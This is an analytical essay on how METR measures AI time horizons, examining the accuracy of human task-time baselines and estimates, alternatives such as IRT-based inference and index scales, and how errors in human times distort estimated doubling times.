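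The obstacle to baselining long tasks is cost. To get four successful baselines for a 40-hour task that half of all baseliners complete, METR would need about eight attempts. If everyone worked the full 40 hours, the attempts would take 320 hours and cost $16,000 to $32,000 in wages before bonuses. Eight such tasks would take about as many hours as all the baselines in TH1 combined.

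## Estimated times checked against measured times

When METR has no usable baseline for a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a human, sometimes with an expert's help. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a baseline can be missing because nobody attempted the task (METR didn't ask anyone to, or no baseliner chose it) or because everyone who tried failed.

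### Where the estimates are

Kwa and colleagues count 169 tasks in TH1, of which 21 (12%) have estimated times. In TH1.1, about 66 of 228 tasks (29%) have estimated times, and the share rises steeply with task length.

| Length of TH1.1 tasks | Tasks | With estimated times | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 66 | 0 | 0% |
| One minute to eight hours | 131 | about 40 | about a third |
| Eight hours or more | 31 | 26 | 84% |

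The middle row comes from subtracting the other two rows from the totals. Its count could be a few tasks higher, depending on how METR counts the RE-Bench tasks, whose eight-hour length is set by design.

Long tasks lack measured times partly because of METR's eight-hour limit on paid attempts. Only someone about twice as fast as usual could finish a 16-hour task in that time.

METR also changed the human times for 26 of the 155 tasks it carried over from TH1 to TH1.1. It gave 13 of those tasks a new definition as well, so their old times may no longer have applied, but it changed only the time for the other 13.

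### How far METR's estimates miss

For some tasks, METR made an estimate before it had successful baselines. It found that about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four of the task's "true" length, which it based on the baseliners' times. About 80% of individual baselines fall within a factor of three of that length.

METR also published the spread of these errors on a logarithmic scale, which is 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single baselines. If the errors follow a bell curve on that scale, as METR assumes, they can be compared with the company records Derek Jones collected.

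| | Within a factor of two | Within a factor of four |
|---|---|---|
| Company estimates for tasks of a few hours | 66% | 95% |
| METR's estimates | 49% | 81% |
| A single METR baseline | 63% | 92% |

METR's estimates are clearly less accurate than those of companies, as one would expect of estimates for a stranger's work. They are typically off by a factor of about 2.9, more than the factor of two that the company records suggested. If the errors are purely random, the average length of the 26 long tasks would typically be off by about 23%, compared with 15% for a factor of two.

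Some of this error comes from variation in the baseliners' times. If METR checked each estimate against the average of two baselines, that variation would account for over a quarter of the variance, and the estimators' typical error would be a factor of 2.4. One timed attempt is therefore only somewhat more reliable than one estimate.

These figures describe only how widely the estimates scatter. METR's calculation assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, so it doesn't show whether the estimators tend to err in the same direction.

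Even without such a tendency, METR expects to have overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks because of regression to the mean. The effect could be large. Suppose the true lengths of METR's longer tasks centre on two hours, and about two thirds of them lie between 30 minutes and eight hours. A task that METR estimated at 16 hours would typically take about seven and a half hours. If the 16 hours came from four baselines instead of an estimate, the typical true length would be about 14 hours.

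There is also a reason to expect the opposite error. METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody completed, but it relies on them for tasks that nobody completed. If an estimate is much too high, someone is more likely to finish the task, and METR can then use the measured time instead. The remaining estimates are therefore disproportionately for tasks that proved hard for people. METR's argument has firmer support because it follows from the scatter alone, whereas this one depends on how many of the 26 long tasks people attempted and failed, which nobody knows.

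### Estimates for week-long tasks

The tasks in TH2, METR's November 2026 suite, extend well beyond the lengths for which METR has many measured times, so for the longest tasks it again relies on estimates of how long people would need. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

At most five tasks in TH1.1 have a measured time of eight hours or more, so comparing estimates with baselines is little help in judging estimates for week-long tasks. The typical error, a factor of 2.9, comes almost entirely from shorter tasks. If it also held for a task estimated at 40 hours, there would be about a two in three chance that the true length was between 14 and 114 hours, or roughly two days to three weeks of work. Estimates could be less accurate for week-long tasks, where more can go wrong unexpectedly, or more accurate,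 because some of the errors about individual steps cancel out.

METR could test for a shared bias in the time estimates without getting a precise time for any single task. With one successful baseline on each of 16 tasks, it could estimate the average bias to within about 35%. Using the same 16 baselines on only four tasks, four per task, would leave an uncertainty of about 63%, because four tasks are too few to average out the estimators' errors. If half of all attempts at a 40-hour task succeed, 16 successes would take about 32 attempts and cost $64,000 to $128,000 in wages at METR's usual rates. That seems a reasonable price for checking the part of the chart that now matters most.

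### Annotators and baseliners on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows in more detail how estimated and measured times can differ. The benchmark contains 500 real repairs to open-source programs such as the plotting library matplotlib. Annotators sorted the repairs by estimated time into four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours.

To calculate time horizons, Kwa and colleagues needed a single time for each band. For the lowest band they used 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15 minutes. They also had baseliners do a few of the repairs. Four tasks from the lowest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so only one fell within the band. The geometric mean of the four times was 32.9 minutes, more than eight times the assigned value. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band took close to the estimated time.

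This pattern makes AI progress look faster than it was. For example, an AI system's horizon might rise from the easiest repairs to those of about two hours, the geometric midpoint of the longer band.

| | Easiest repairs | Longer repairs | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' times | 3.9 minutes | 120 minutes | 31-fold | 4.9 |
| Baseliners' times | 32.9 minutes | about 120 minutes | 3.6-fold | 1.9 |

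Both rows cover the same calendar time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 70 days using the annotators' times, and at that rate the doublings in the first row take a little under a year. The second row has only 1.9 doublings in the same period, which gives a doubling time of about 185 days.

METR's own tasks gave a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024, so the correction more than closes the gap between the two benchmarks. They would agree exactly if the easiest repairs had taken baseliners 22 minutes on average instead of 33. An overshoot of this size isn't surprising, because the 33-minute average comes from only four widely scattered times, which are compatible with a true average anywhere from about six minutes to three hours. The baselines make it likely that the annotators' times exaggerate growth, but they can't show by how much.

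The annotators may also have been less wrong than the eightfold gap suggests, because they chose a time band and the figure of 3.9 minutes came later. If they expected most repairs in the lowest band to take around ten minutes, the baseliners took a little over three times as long as expected.

Familiarity with the code may explain another part of the gap, because the annotators had in mind an engineer who already knew the codebase a little. If the baseliners needed an extra half hour per task to find their way around, a four-minute repair would take them 34 minutes and a two-hour repair two and a half hours, which is close to the measured times. The estimates could then be right for engineers who know the code, and the measured times for those new to it. In that case, the 70-day doubling time would be a fair measure of progress relative to the first group.

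Timing a few engineers who had already spent an afternoon with the code would distinguish between the two explanations. If they still needed half an hour for the easiest repairs, the annotators misjudged how long the work takes.

### Inferring human time from AI performance

Researchers can also try to avoid timing people altogether. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work out how hard each task is from which AI models solve it, and then convert the difficulty into human time. They use a version of item response theory with the formula

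P = σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the probability that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. The number a, called the discrimination, sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The fitting procedure estimates all three from a large table of successes and failures across several benchmarks.

The resulting difficulties have no natural unit. To give them one, Liu and colleagues took METR's 170 tasks from TH1, whose human times they had, and fitted a straight line:

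log h = slope × b + intercept

where h is the human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. If a task with a human time of 30 minutes has a difficulty of 1, a task from another benchmark with a difficulty of 3 gets a human time of 30 × 2.26², or about two and a half hours. Nobody has to time that task or even read its description.

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's human times. Because the tasks range from a second to 30 hours, a line can explain that much of the variation and still be far off on individual tasks. For example, if about two thirds of the tasks are within a factor of 20 of the middle one, the unexplained 19% amounts to a typical error of a factor of about 3.7, which would be larger than the error in METR's own estimates.

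### Tests on other benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks for which some human times exist. On SWE-bench Verified, BRIDGE's times rise from band to band and match the annotators' bands much better than the alternatives the team tried. But the four baselines suggest that the lowest band is too short for METR's contractors, who supplied most of the times used to calibrate BRIDGE, so a method that reproduced their working times should have put many of the easiest repairs above 15 minutes. Perhaps the four baselines were unusually slow, or perhaps AI models find these repairs easier than their length suggests because the repairs come from popular public programs that the models may know well.

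The other benchmark, Cybench, consists of cybersecurity puzzles from four competitions. Its human time is the first-solve time, which is how long it took until someone in the competition solved the puzzle. BRIDGE's estimates were between half and twice the first-solve time for 92.3% of the puzzles.

This figure is impressive, but Liu and colleagues had to leave out every puzzle that no model solved, because the method can't reliably estimate their difficulty. The remaining puzzles seem to have been similar in length, and BRIDGE explained only 45% of the variation in their times. If that percentage refers to the logarithms of the times and the errors follow a bell curve, guessing the same middling time for every puzzle would have come within a factor of two on about 80% of them.

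A first-solve time is the fastest competitor's time, while METR's human times are averages over several people. Predictions calibrated on METR's averages should therefore be longer than first-solve times. The close match may mean that two errors cancelled out, for instance because the models were unusually good at this kind of puzzle.

BRIDGE needs solved tasks, which limits how much it can help METR. It works best on tasks that some models solve and others don't, but METR lacks measured times mainly for very long tasks, which until recently hardly any model could do.

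### The risk of circular reasoning

Using BRIDGE, Liu and colleagues found that the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles about every six months. They describe this as "independent validation" of METR's trend, but it is only partly independent.

BRIDGE's argument for the straight line starts from METR's result. If ability θ rises steadily over time while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, then θ must rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it should also rise linearly with the logarithm of human time. The close fit to METR's tasks supports the straight line independently of this argument. But the fit uses METR's human times, so any bias in them carries over to BRIDGE's estimates. If METR's times are double what they should be, so are BRIDGE's, and if they are wrong by a factor that changes with task length, the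 slope of the line is wrong too.

Liu and colleagues found, without using human times, that ability rises steadily, by about 1.7 units a year. They needed METR's times only to convert those 1.7 units into two doublings.

The inferred times are a bigger problem when researchers use them to measure AI progress, because BRIDGE treats a task that AI models often fail as long, whether or not it takes people long. On tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, where AI horizons have been 40 to 100 times shorter, BRIDGE would assign well over an hour to a task that takes a person two minutes. On such a scale, AI models succeed at "short" tasks and fail at "long" ones by construction, which hides their weakness in using a screen. Measured times can reveal that weakness because they don't depend on which tasks AI models fail.

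BRIDGE and METR also differ on how capable particular models are, even though they agree on the doubling time. Liu and colleagues rank Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first, with a horizon of roughly two hours. METR gave the same model 289 minutes, almost five hours, on TH1. The difference may come from the other benchmarks in BRIDGE, which include data-science contests and office work from 44 occupations.

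Liu and colleagues had outcomes for only 51% of the possible pairs of model and task, but when they deleted half of those, BRIDGE's ranking of tasks by difficulty barely changed (a correlation of 0.97). This shows that they had enough AI results, but it doesn't test whether the human times are right. BRIDGE is useful for spotting suspicious estimates. If METR's estimate for a task is 20 hours and BRIDGE's is two, the task is a good candidate for a human baseline.

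### Asking language models for human times

A cheaper substitute is to ask a language model how long a task would take a person. Liu and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They gave the models the full task description and several reference points across the expected range of difficulty, then asked them to estimate how many minutes an expert would need and to justify the estimate.

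On Cybench, both models ranked the puzzles in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they took people. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were bunched together, so the longer time bands were hard to tell apart. BRIDGE's estimates were closer to the human times on both benchmarks.

Bunched estimates, which are too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, make AI progress look slower than it is, whereas the SWE-bench annotators' times make it look faster. Suppose a language model estimates that ten-minute tasks take 20 minutes and eight-hour tasks take four hours. If an AI system advances from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, the length of task it can complete has doubled 5.6 times, but the estimates would show only 3.6 doublings.

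Asking the same model for hundreds of estimates doesn't remove such errors, and neither would having one person estimate every task. The models could tell longer Cybench puzzles from shorter ones, but they were weakest at estimating how much longer one task is than another, which a time horizon also depends on.

Some published time horizons already rely on machine estimates. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to a machine-learning benchmark, using a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need without AI help. A single curve fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 very well, but this doesn't show that the estimated times are accurate. The curve would fit just as well if the language model had halved all the times, which would change the horizons, or compressed their range evenly, which would change the doubling time. Timing a few researchers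 on the shortest and longest tasks would show whether the estimates have either error.

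## Whether human time predicts what is hard for AI

Even accurate human times would make a poor scale if long tasks weren't harder for AI than short ones. For example, a person needs a long time to add up a thousand numbers by hand, but a computer can do it almost instantly. This is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures what people take it to measure. Nguyen and Fithian use METR's data to examine two parts of this question: whether human time predicts which tasks are hard for AI, and whether each doubling of human time marks a similar step in difficulty. They assume that METR's tasks resemble real work and that its human times are sound.

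### The original correlation

For each task in TH1, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the AI models and compared the average with the logarithm of human time. Human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success (R² ≈ 0.83), so AI models as a group do worse on tasks that take people longer.

Human time is a much weaker guide to whether one system will complete one task than to average success rates across systems. Suppose ten models attempt two one-hour tasks. Five always complete the first and never the second, and the other five do the reverse. Both tasks have the same average success rate, 50%, as their equal human times would suggest, but human time doesn't help predict which models will complete which task.

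Real results look somewhat like this. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if METR's curves gave the right probability for every attempt, a system's repeated runs at a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%. A system can usually either do a task or not, and which it is often depends on something other than human time.

The wide range of task lengths also raises the correlation. If METR's tasks covered only a third as many doublings in length, with the same scatter around the line, R² would drop from 0.83 to about 0.35. This matters when comparing today's leading systems, which complete nearly all the short tasks and can be distinguished only by their results on the longest ones.

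### Ord's explanation of why length matters

The philosopher Toby Ord has a simple explanation for the correlation. A long task has many steps, and failing at any one of them can ruin the whole. If an AI system runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human time, its success rate declines like the radioactivity of a decaying sample:

S = (1/2)^(t/h)

Here S is the success rate, t is the task's human time and h is the system's time horizon, which acts as a half-life. A system with a one-hour horizon would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Survival analysts call this pattern a constant hazard rate.

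Ord's formula roughly fits METR's results. It implies that a system's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of the 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

Gus Hamilton later tried a more flexible formula, in which the risk can change as the task goes on:

S = (1/2)^((t/h)^K)

This is Ord's formula when K is 1. If K is lower, the risk of failure falls as the system gets further into the task. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.4 for people. Ord accepts that the risk isn't constant. The value of K makes a large difference to the predicted success rate on tasks well beyond the horizon.

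| Length of the task | Constant risk (K = 1) | AI systems (K = 0.6) | People (K = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 67% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| Sixteen times the horizon | under 0.01% | 3% | 12% |

People may do better on long tasks because they are better at noticing and fixing their mistakes. But Ord points out that the same pattern can appear when the data combine people of different abilities, even if each person's risk of failing is constant. Mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length has a similar effect on the results for AI.

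METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's formula, but Hamilton's formula puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies. The data aren't enough to determine the exact shape of the curve, but it remains plausible, as Ord suggests, that length makes a task harder for AI when it adds steps that can go wrong. If so, human time should be a poor guide to what is hard for AI wherever extra length adds no such steps.

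### A flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, using results from 26 AI systems. They started from a version of METR's model in which all systems share one slope:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α is the system's ability, and β sets how much each doubling of human time t lowers those odds. In their first model, Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The curve could bend or level off but not fall, so the model could not treat longer tasks as easier on average.

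Their second model comes from item response theory. Each task gets its own difficulty, θ, made up of three parts:

θ = f(log₂ t) + an effect of the task's family + the task's own deviation

The suite has 79 families, or groups of related tasks. The odds of success depend on α − βθ. Two tasks with the same human time can have very different difficulties, and the fitting procedure estimates both the difficulties and the curve f from the AI results. Because repeated runs tend to agree, the procedure doesn't count eight identical failures as eight independent pieces of evidence.

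In the resulting curve, difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Elsewhere it rises in a nearly straight line, as METR assumes. Raising a system's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

To check that the extra flexibility wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both models predicted better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era systems, whose METR horizons were between two and 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence for the flat stretch comes from pooling the systems.

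Some of the new horizons for these systems fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, all the models produce nearly the same success curves. The correction therefore matters a lot for interpreting the chart around GPT-4 but very little for judging the best systems of early 2026.

The flat stretch may come from how METR built its task suite. Nearly all the tasks under a minute are single questions, whereas most longer ones require a system to work at a computer, run commands and submit a result. A model that couldn't do these things would be about as likely to fail a three-minute task as a 20-minute one. Random errors in human times could also flatten the curve by mixing up the order of tasks within the stretch. Time spent reading instructions is a less likely cause, since it should make difficulty rise faster with human time.

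### Two plots for checking the scale

Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing two plots alongside time horizons. One shows each task as a point, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical. A fitted curve runs through the points, inside a band that marks their typical spread. A straight reference line has the slope at which human time would explain half the variation in difficulty. Human time is a weak predictor of difficulty where the curve is much flatter than this line, which happens between two and 30 minutes.

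The other plot shows each AI system's predicted success rate, by release date, on tasks of fixed lengths from 15 seconds to 16 hours. If human time predicts difficulty for AI well, the lines for different lengths should be far apart, but the lines for four and 15 minutes nearly touch. A system with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly better at tasks of any length than one with a four-minute horizon. This is easy to miss on METR's chart, where the two horizons are almost two doublings apart.

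Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, α, without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. Their own corrected horizons matched METR's less well. METR's straight line seems to have measured general ability on the suite quite accurately, although it is a mistake to read the result as minutes. Each system's position depends on its results on every task, so a local flat stretch barely moves it.

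This supports the trend, because the steady rise on METR's chart also appears in a measure that allows for the flat stretch. Biased human times could still distort the doubling time, because someone has to decide how many doublings a given gain in ability equals.

The curve could bend again beyond about 30 hours, where these tasks end. If week-long tasks are only slightly harder for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement could raise a system's horizon from a day to a week. If they are much harder, real progress could look like stagnation. A straight-line model can't show either bend, so the first plot would be especially useful for TH2, whose tasks are much longer.

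### Tasks that are longer only for people

A change that slows people down can leave AI unaffected. In one test, scrambling the file names raised the human time from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. With METR's average slope of about 0.6, the formula predicts a fall to about 21%. People use file names to decide where to look, while a model can quickly open and read many files. The rise may be chance, but the predicted fall didn't happen.

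METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives more examples where length is a poor guide to difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slow decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which would be misleading because a question about an hour-long video may need no more steps than one about a short clip.

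Irrelevant footage doesn't seem to explain the weak relationship. On another benchmark, METR ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,000 questions labeled with the length of video needed to answer them. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero. These cases fit Ord's explanation well. They are weaker evidence against human time as a predictor of difficulty, because a person who can skip through a video may not need much more time for a long one either.

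The same caution applies to SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and o1's success, which was surprising because the jobs look much like those in METR's own suite. But clients don't pay strictly by the hour, so this is stronger evidence that price is a poor substitute for human time than that human time fails to predict what is hard for AI.

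Mertens and colleagues (2026) used thousands of worker evaluations of tasks from the labour market. Nguyen and Fithian report that the study found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a wide range of economically relevant work. The strong correlation METR found may therefore be partly specific to its software tasks.

### Differences between fields

Human time could predict difficulty within each field but still be a poor scale for comparing tasks across fields. METR fitted its curve to nine existing benchmarks and found time horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software, science questions and mathematics contests. The horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a one-hour programming task and a one-minute task with a mouse could be about equally hard for the same model.

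Inaccurate mouse clicks, rather than task length, may be one reason models do poorly on computer-use benchmarks. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of failures on its benchmark to them, and a model that can't click reliably will fail at jobs that take a person seconds. But poor performance on WebArena is harder to explain this way, because models could read the underlying structure of the web pages.

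These results describe models up to early 2025, so the gaps may be quite different now. Growth rates varied less across fields than the horizons did. Horizons doubled every two to six months in software and reasoning and at similar rates in computer use, though the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

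The comparison is rough because many of the human times were estimates. For a mathematics contest, METR's Thomas Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and divided the exam's three hours among the questions on that basis. For benchmarks that published only an overall score, METR had to assume how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. These assumptions could easily change a time horizon by a factor of two or three, but it is hard to imagine an error large enough to explain a 40-fold gap.

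The essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"* (2025) questions whether any single scale could measure very different abilities. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but that doesn't mean Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. This is a good argument against treating time as a universal measure of difficulty. It is less damaging to METR's chart, which needs only a reliable statistical relationship between time and difficulty among similar tasks, and that relationship exists for software tasks.

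### Messy tasks and tasks that need judgment

*The "Length" of "Horizons"* raises a stronger objection to the kind of task METR uses. A benchmark task needs a precise, automatic test of success, so somebody must already know what a solution looks like. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows that yet. AI companies can also train models on whatever they can score automatically, so AI may be unusually good at the tasks that are easiest to measure.

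Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the task or a mistake can't be undone. Models did worse on messier tasks than human time alone predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. A scale based only on human time would therefore overstate how capable AI is at messy work.

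The trend held up better. When Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half, success rates improved at similar speeds in both. But no task scored above eight out of 16 for messiness, and the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score at least nine. The result supports extending the trend to slightly messier software work, but it is weak evidence about research or management.

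METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that call for judgment. METR found none of the models' work on designing AI evaluations useful, but Faisal reports signs of improvement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier was "clearly below" it. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

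There are too few of these tasks to calculate a growth rate, but they show that a system can have a time horizon of a working week on checkable tasks and still struggle with judgments that people make in much less time. In a related finding, the three measures on which Epoch AI detected an acceleration in progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct answers are easy to verify and therefore easy to train on.

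Data from inside AI companies suggest a wide gap between METR's time horizons and those for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the horizon for real work at an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. This conflicts with METR's original paper, which found similar trends on messy and less messy tasks.

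Part of this gap may come from whose time is measured. METR times skilled newcomers, and its contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers on a few jobs in a real codebase. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own staff would need, familiarity alone could account for much of a 33-fold difference. Employees may also assign jobs that are unclear or impossible, whereas METR's tasks come with precise instructions. The slowdown is the most direct sign yet that AI may be improving at different speeds on the two kinds of work, but four months of data from one company isn't enough to overturn a trend of several years.

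### Scales that don't use human time

If human time is an unreliable guide to difficulty, one option is to measure AI progress without it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes one such method, which is used for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Any one benchmark can compare only models of similar ability, so the index links benchmarks through models tested on more than one.

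For example, suppose model A scores 60% on an old benchmark and zero on a new one, model B scores 95% and 20%, and model C scores 100% and 70%. Neither benchmark alone can measure all three models well, but B's scores on both show how much harder the new one is. The index can then put A and C on a common scale without anyone timing a person. The index now uses a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes its own index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon.

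An index avoids every error in human times, and it can draw on far more tasks than anyone could afford to time people on. But it can't remove the bias towards checkable work, because most of the benchmarks it uses also need automatic scoring. Its units are also abstract. In the models of Nguyen and Fithian, a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds of success on any given task by the same factor. That is precise, but a manager can't tell from it whether a system could take over a two-day job.

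People who use an index for forecasting therefore tend to convert it back into time. The estimates that Naam criticizes, for example, converted Epoch's scores into METR horizons. This conversion depends on METR's human times, including the poorly measured ones for long tasks, so it introduces errors that the index didn't have. An index is safer for judging whether AI progress has sped up, but estimating how much human work a system can replace requires measuring how long people take to do that work.

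## How errors in human time change the trend

Anyone who converts AI ability into human time carries the errors in those times into the result. A little algebra shows how much damage each kind of error does. If the time horizon doubles every d months, then

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + T/d

where h₀ is the horizon at the start and h is the horizon T months later. METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so this equation appears on it as a straight line with a slope of 1/d. Errors in human times can shift the line, tilt it or bend it.

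### Constant bias and the dates of milestones

If every recorded human time is k times the true one, every estimated horizon is also k times its true value. On a log₂ scale, this raises the trend line by log₂ k without changing its slope. The line therefore reaches any given horizon d × log₂ k months too early, where d is the doubling time in months.

Whether a forecaster needs to correct for this depends on whose time the milestone refers to. Suppose the milestone is a task that takes one month of work, or 167 hours. If that means a month for someone like METR's baseliners, the milestone and the horizon are in the same units and no correction is needed. If it means a month for an experienced employee, and the same task takes a baseliner k months, METR's horizon has to reach k × 167 hours, which takes an extra d × log₂ k months.

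| Ratio k | Doublings | Delay at a 3.6-month doubling time | Delay at a 7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |

A ratio of 1.3 corresponds to the average overrun of software projects, and 2.3 to the typical spread between baseliners. The ratios of 5 and 18 are the lowest and highest METR found when comparing its contractors' times with its maintainers'. These two ratios probably overstate the delay for month-long jobs, since newcomers catch up as they learn.

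The faster AI improves, the less a constant bias matters. At the current pace, a 30% error in human times shifts the date when AI reaches a given time horizon by about six weeks. When the doubling time was still seven months, Kwa and colleagues wrote that even if their horizons were off by a factor of ten, the trend would lead within a decade to AI agents that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

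### Length-dependent bias and the doubling time

A simple way to describe a bias that changes with task length is

log(recorded time) = a + b × log(true time)

The number a is a constant bias. The recorded times are too close together if b is below 1 and too far apart if it is above 1. Each doubling of the true horizon adds b doublings to the recorded one, so the true doubling time is b × d, where d is the recorded doubling time.

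If b = 0.9, recorded doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months correspond to true doubling times of 3.2 and 6.3 months. If b = 1.1, the true doubling times are 4.0 and 7.7 months.

These changes are small compared with the errors that cause them. If true task lengths span a factor of 10,000 and b is 0.9, the recorded lengths span a factor of only about 4,000. The longest tasks' recorded lengths are then 2.5 times too short relative to the shortest tasks', but the doubling time is off by only a tenth. The same 2.5-fold error changes the doubling time much more when the tasks span a narrower range. Between one-hour and 16-hour tasks, it gives a b of 0.67 if the long tasks' recorded lengths are too short, or 1.33 if they are too long. If the recorded doubling time is 3.6 months, the true one could then be 2.4 or 4.8 months.

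In a note on limitations for METR, one of the original paper's authors applies this reasoning to the oldest models, arguing that it doesn't matter much whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. A straight line from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes gives a doubling time of 6.3 months. Starting from half a second gives 5.4 months, and starting from three seconds gives 6.7. METR's fitted line would move less, because it also uses the models in between.

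### What an eight-hour limit does to measured times

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025) questions METR's baselines because people could drop tasks that weren't going well, and because METR mostly stopped people at eight hours but averaged only the successful attempts. The time limit alone can cause a large bias that depends on task length. The table simulates this bias, assuming that people's times vary as much as those of METR's baseliners and that everyone keeps working until they finish or reach the limit.

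| True typical time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 1.0 hour |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

An AI system that advances from one-hour to 16-hour tasks has doubled its horizon four times, but these recorded times show only 2.4 doublings. This makes b about 0.6, so progress would look much slower than it is.

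METR's data can't be this badly distorted, because METR estimated the human times for most of the longest tasks instead of measuring them. The time limit probably matters more for tasks of around four hours, where most people succeed but the slowest don't finish in time.

### Why random error makes progress look faster

Random errors mostly cancel in an average. But sorting tasks by recorded length introduces regression to the mean, so the longest recorded times tend to be too long and the shortest too short.

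The size of this effect depends on λ, the share of the variance in recorded times that reflects real differences in length:

λ = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

Here both variances are of the logarithms of the times. Let m be the logarithm of the middle of the task range. For a task with recorded log time w, the best guess of the true log time is m + λ(w − m), which is closer to the middle. The AI system's recorded horizon is the label at which it succeeds half the time, and tasks with that label have a typical true length equal to the system's true horizon. So

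log(recorded horizon) = m + (log(true horizon) − m)/λ

Measured in doublings, the recorded horizon is 1/λ times as far from the middle as the true one. If λ = 0.8 and the middle is one hour, a system whose true horizon grows from one hour to 16 appears to go from one hour to 32, which is five doublings instead of four. Random error therefore makes progress look faster than it is, and the true doubling time is d/λ, where d is the recorded doubling time.

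METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices gives the spread of errors, on a natural logarithmic scale, as 0.78 for one baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n baselines divides the baseline error variance by n. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the real variance is (ln(longest/shortest))²/12. The last two columns show the true doubling time when the recorded one is 3.6 months.

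| Range of true task lengths | λ with three baselines per task | λ with estimates only | True doubling time, baselines | True doubling time, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 0.97 | 0.87 | 3.7 months | 4.2 months |
| 100-fold | 0.90 | 0.62 | 4.0 months | 5.8 months |
| 16-fold | 0.76 | 0.37 | 4.7 months | 9.8 months |

When tasks vary widely in length, the errors are small compared with the real differences in length, so λ is close to 1. λ is lower over a narrow range of lengths, where the same errors make up much of the recorded variation.

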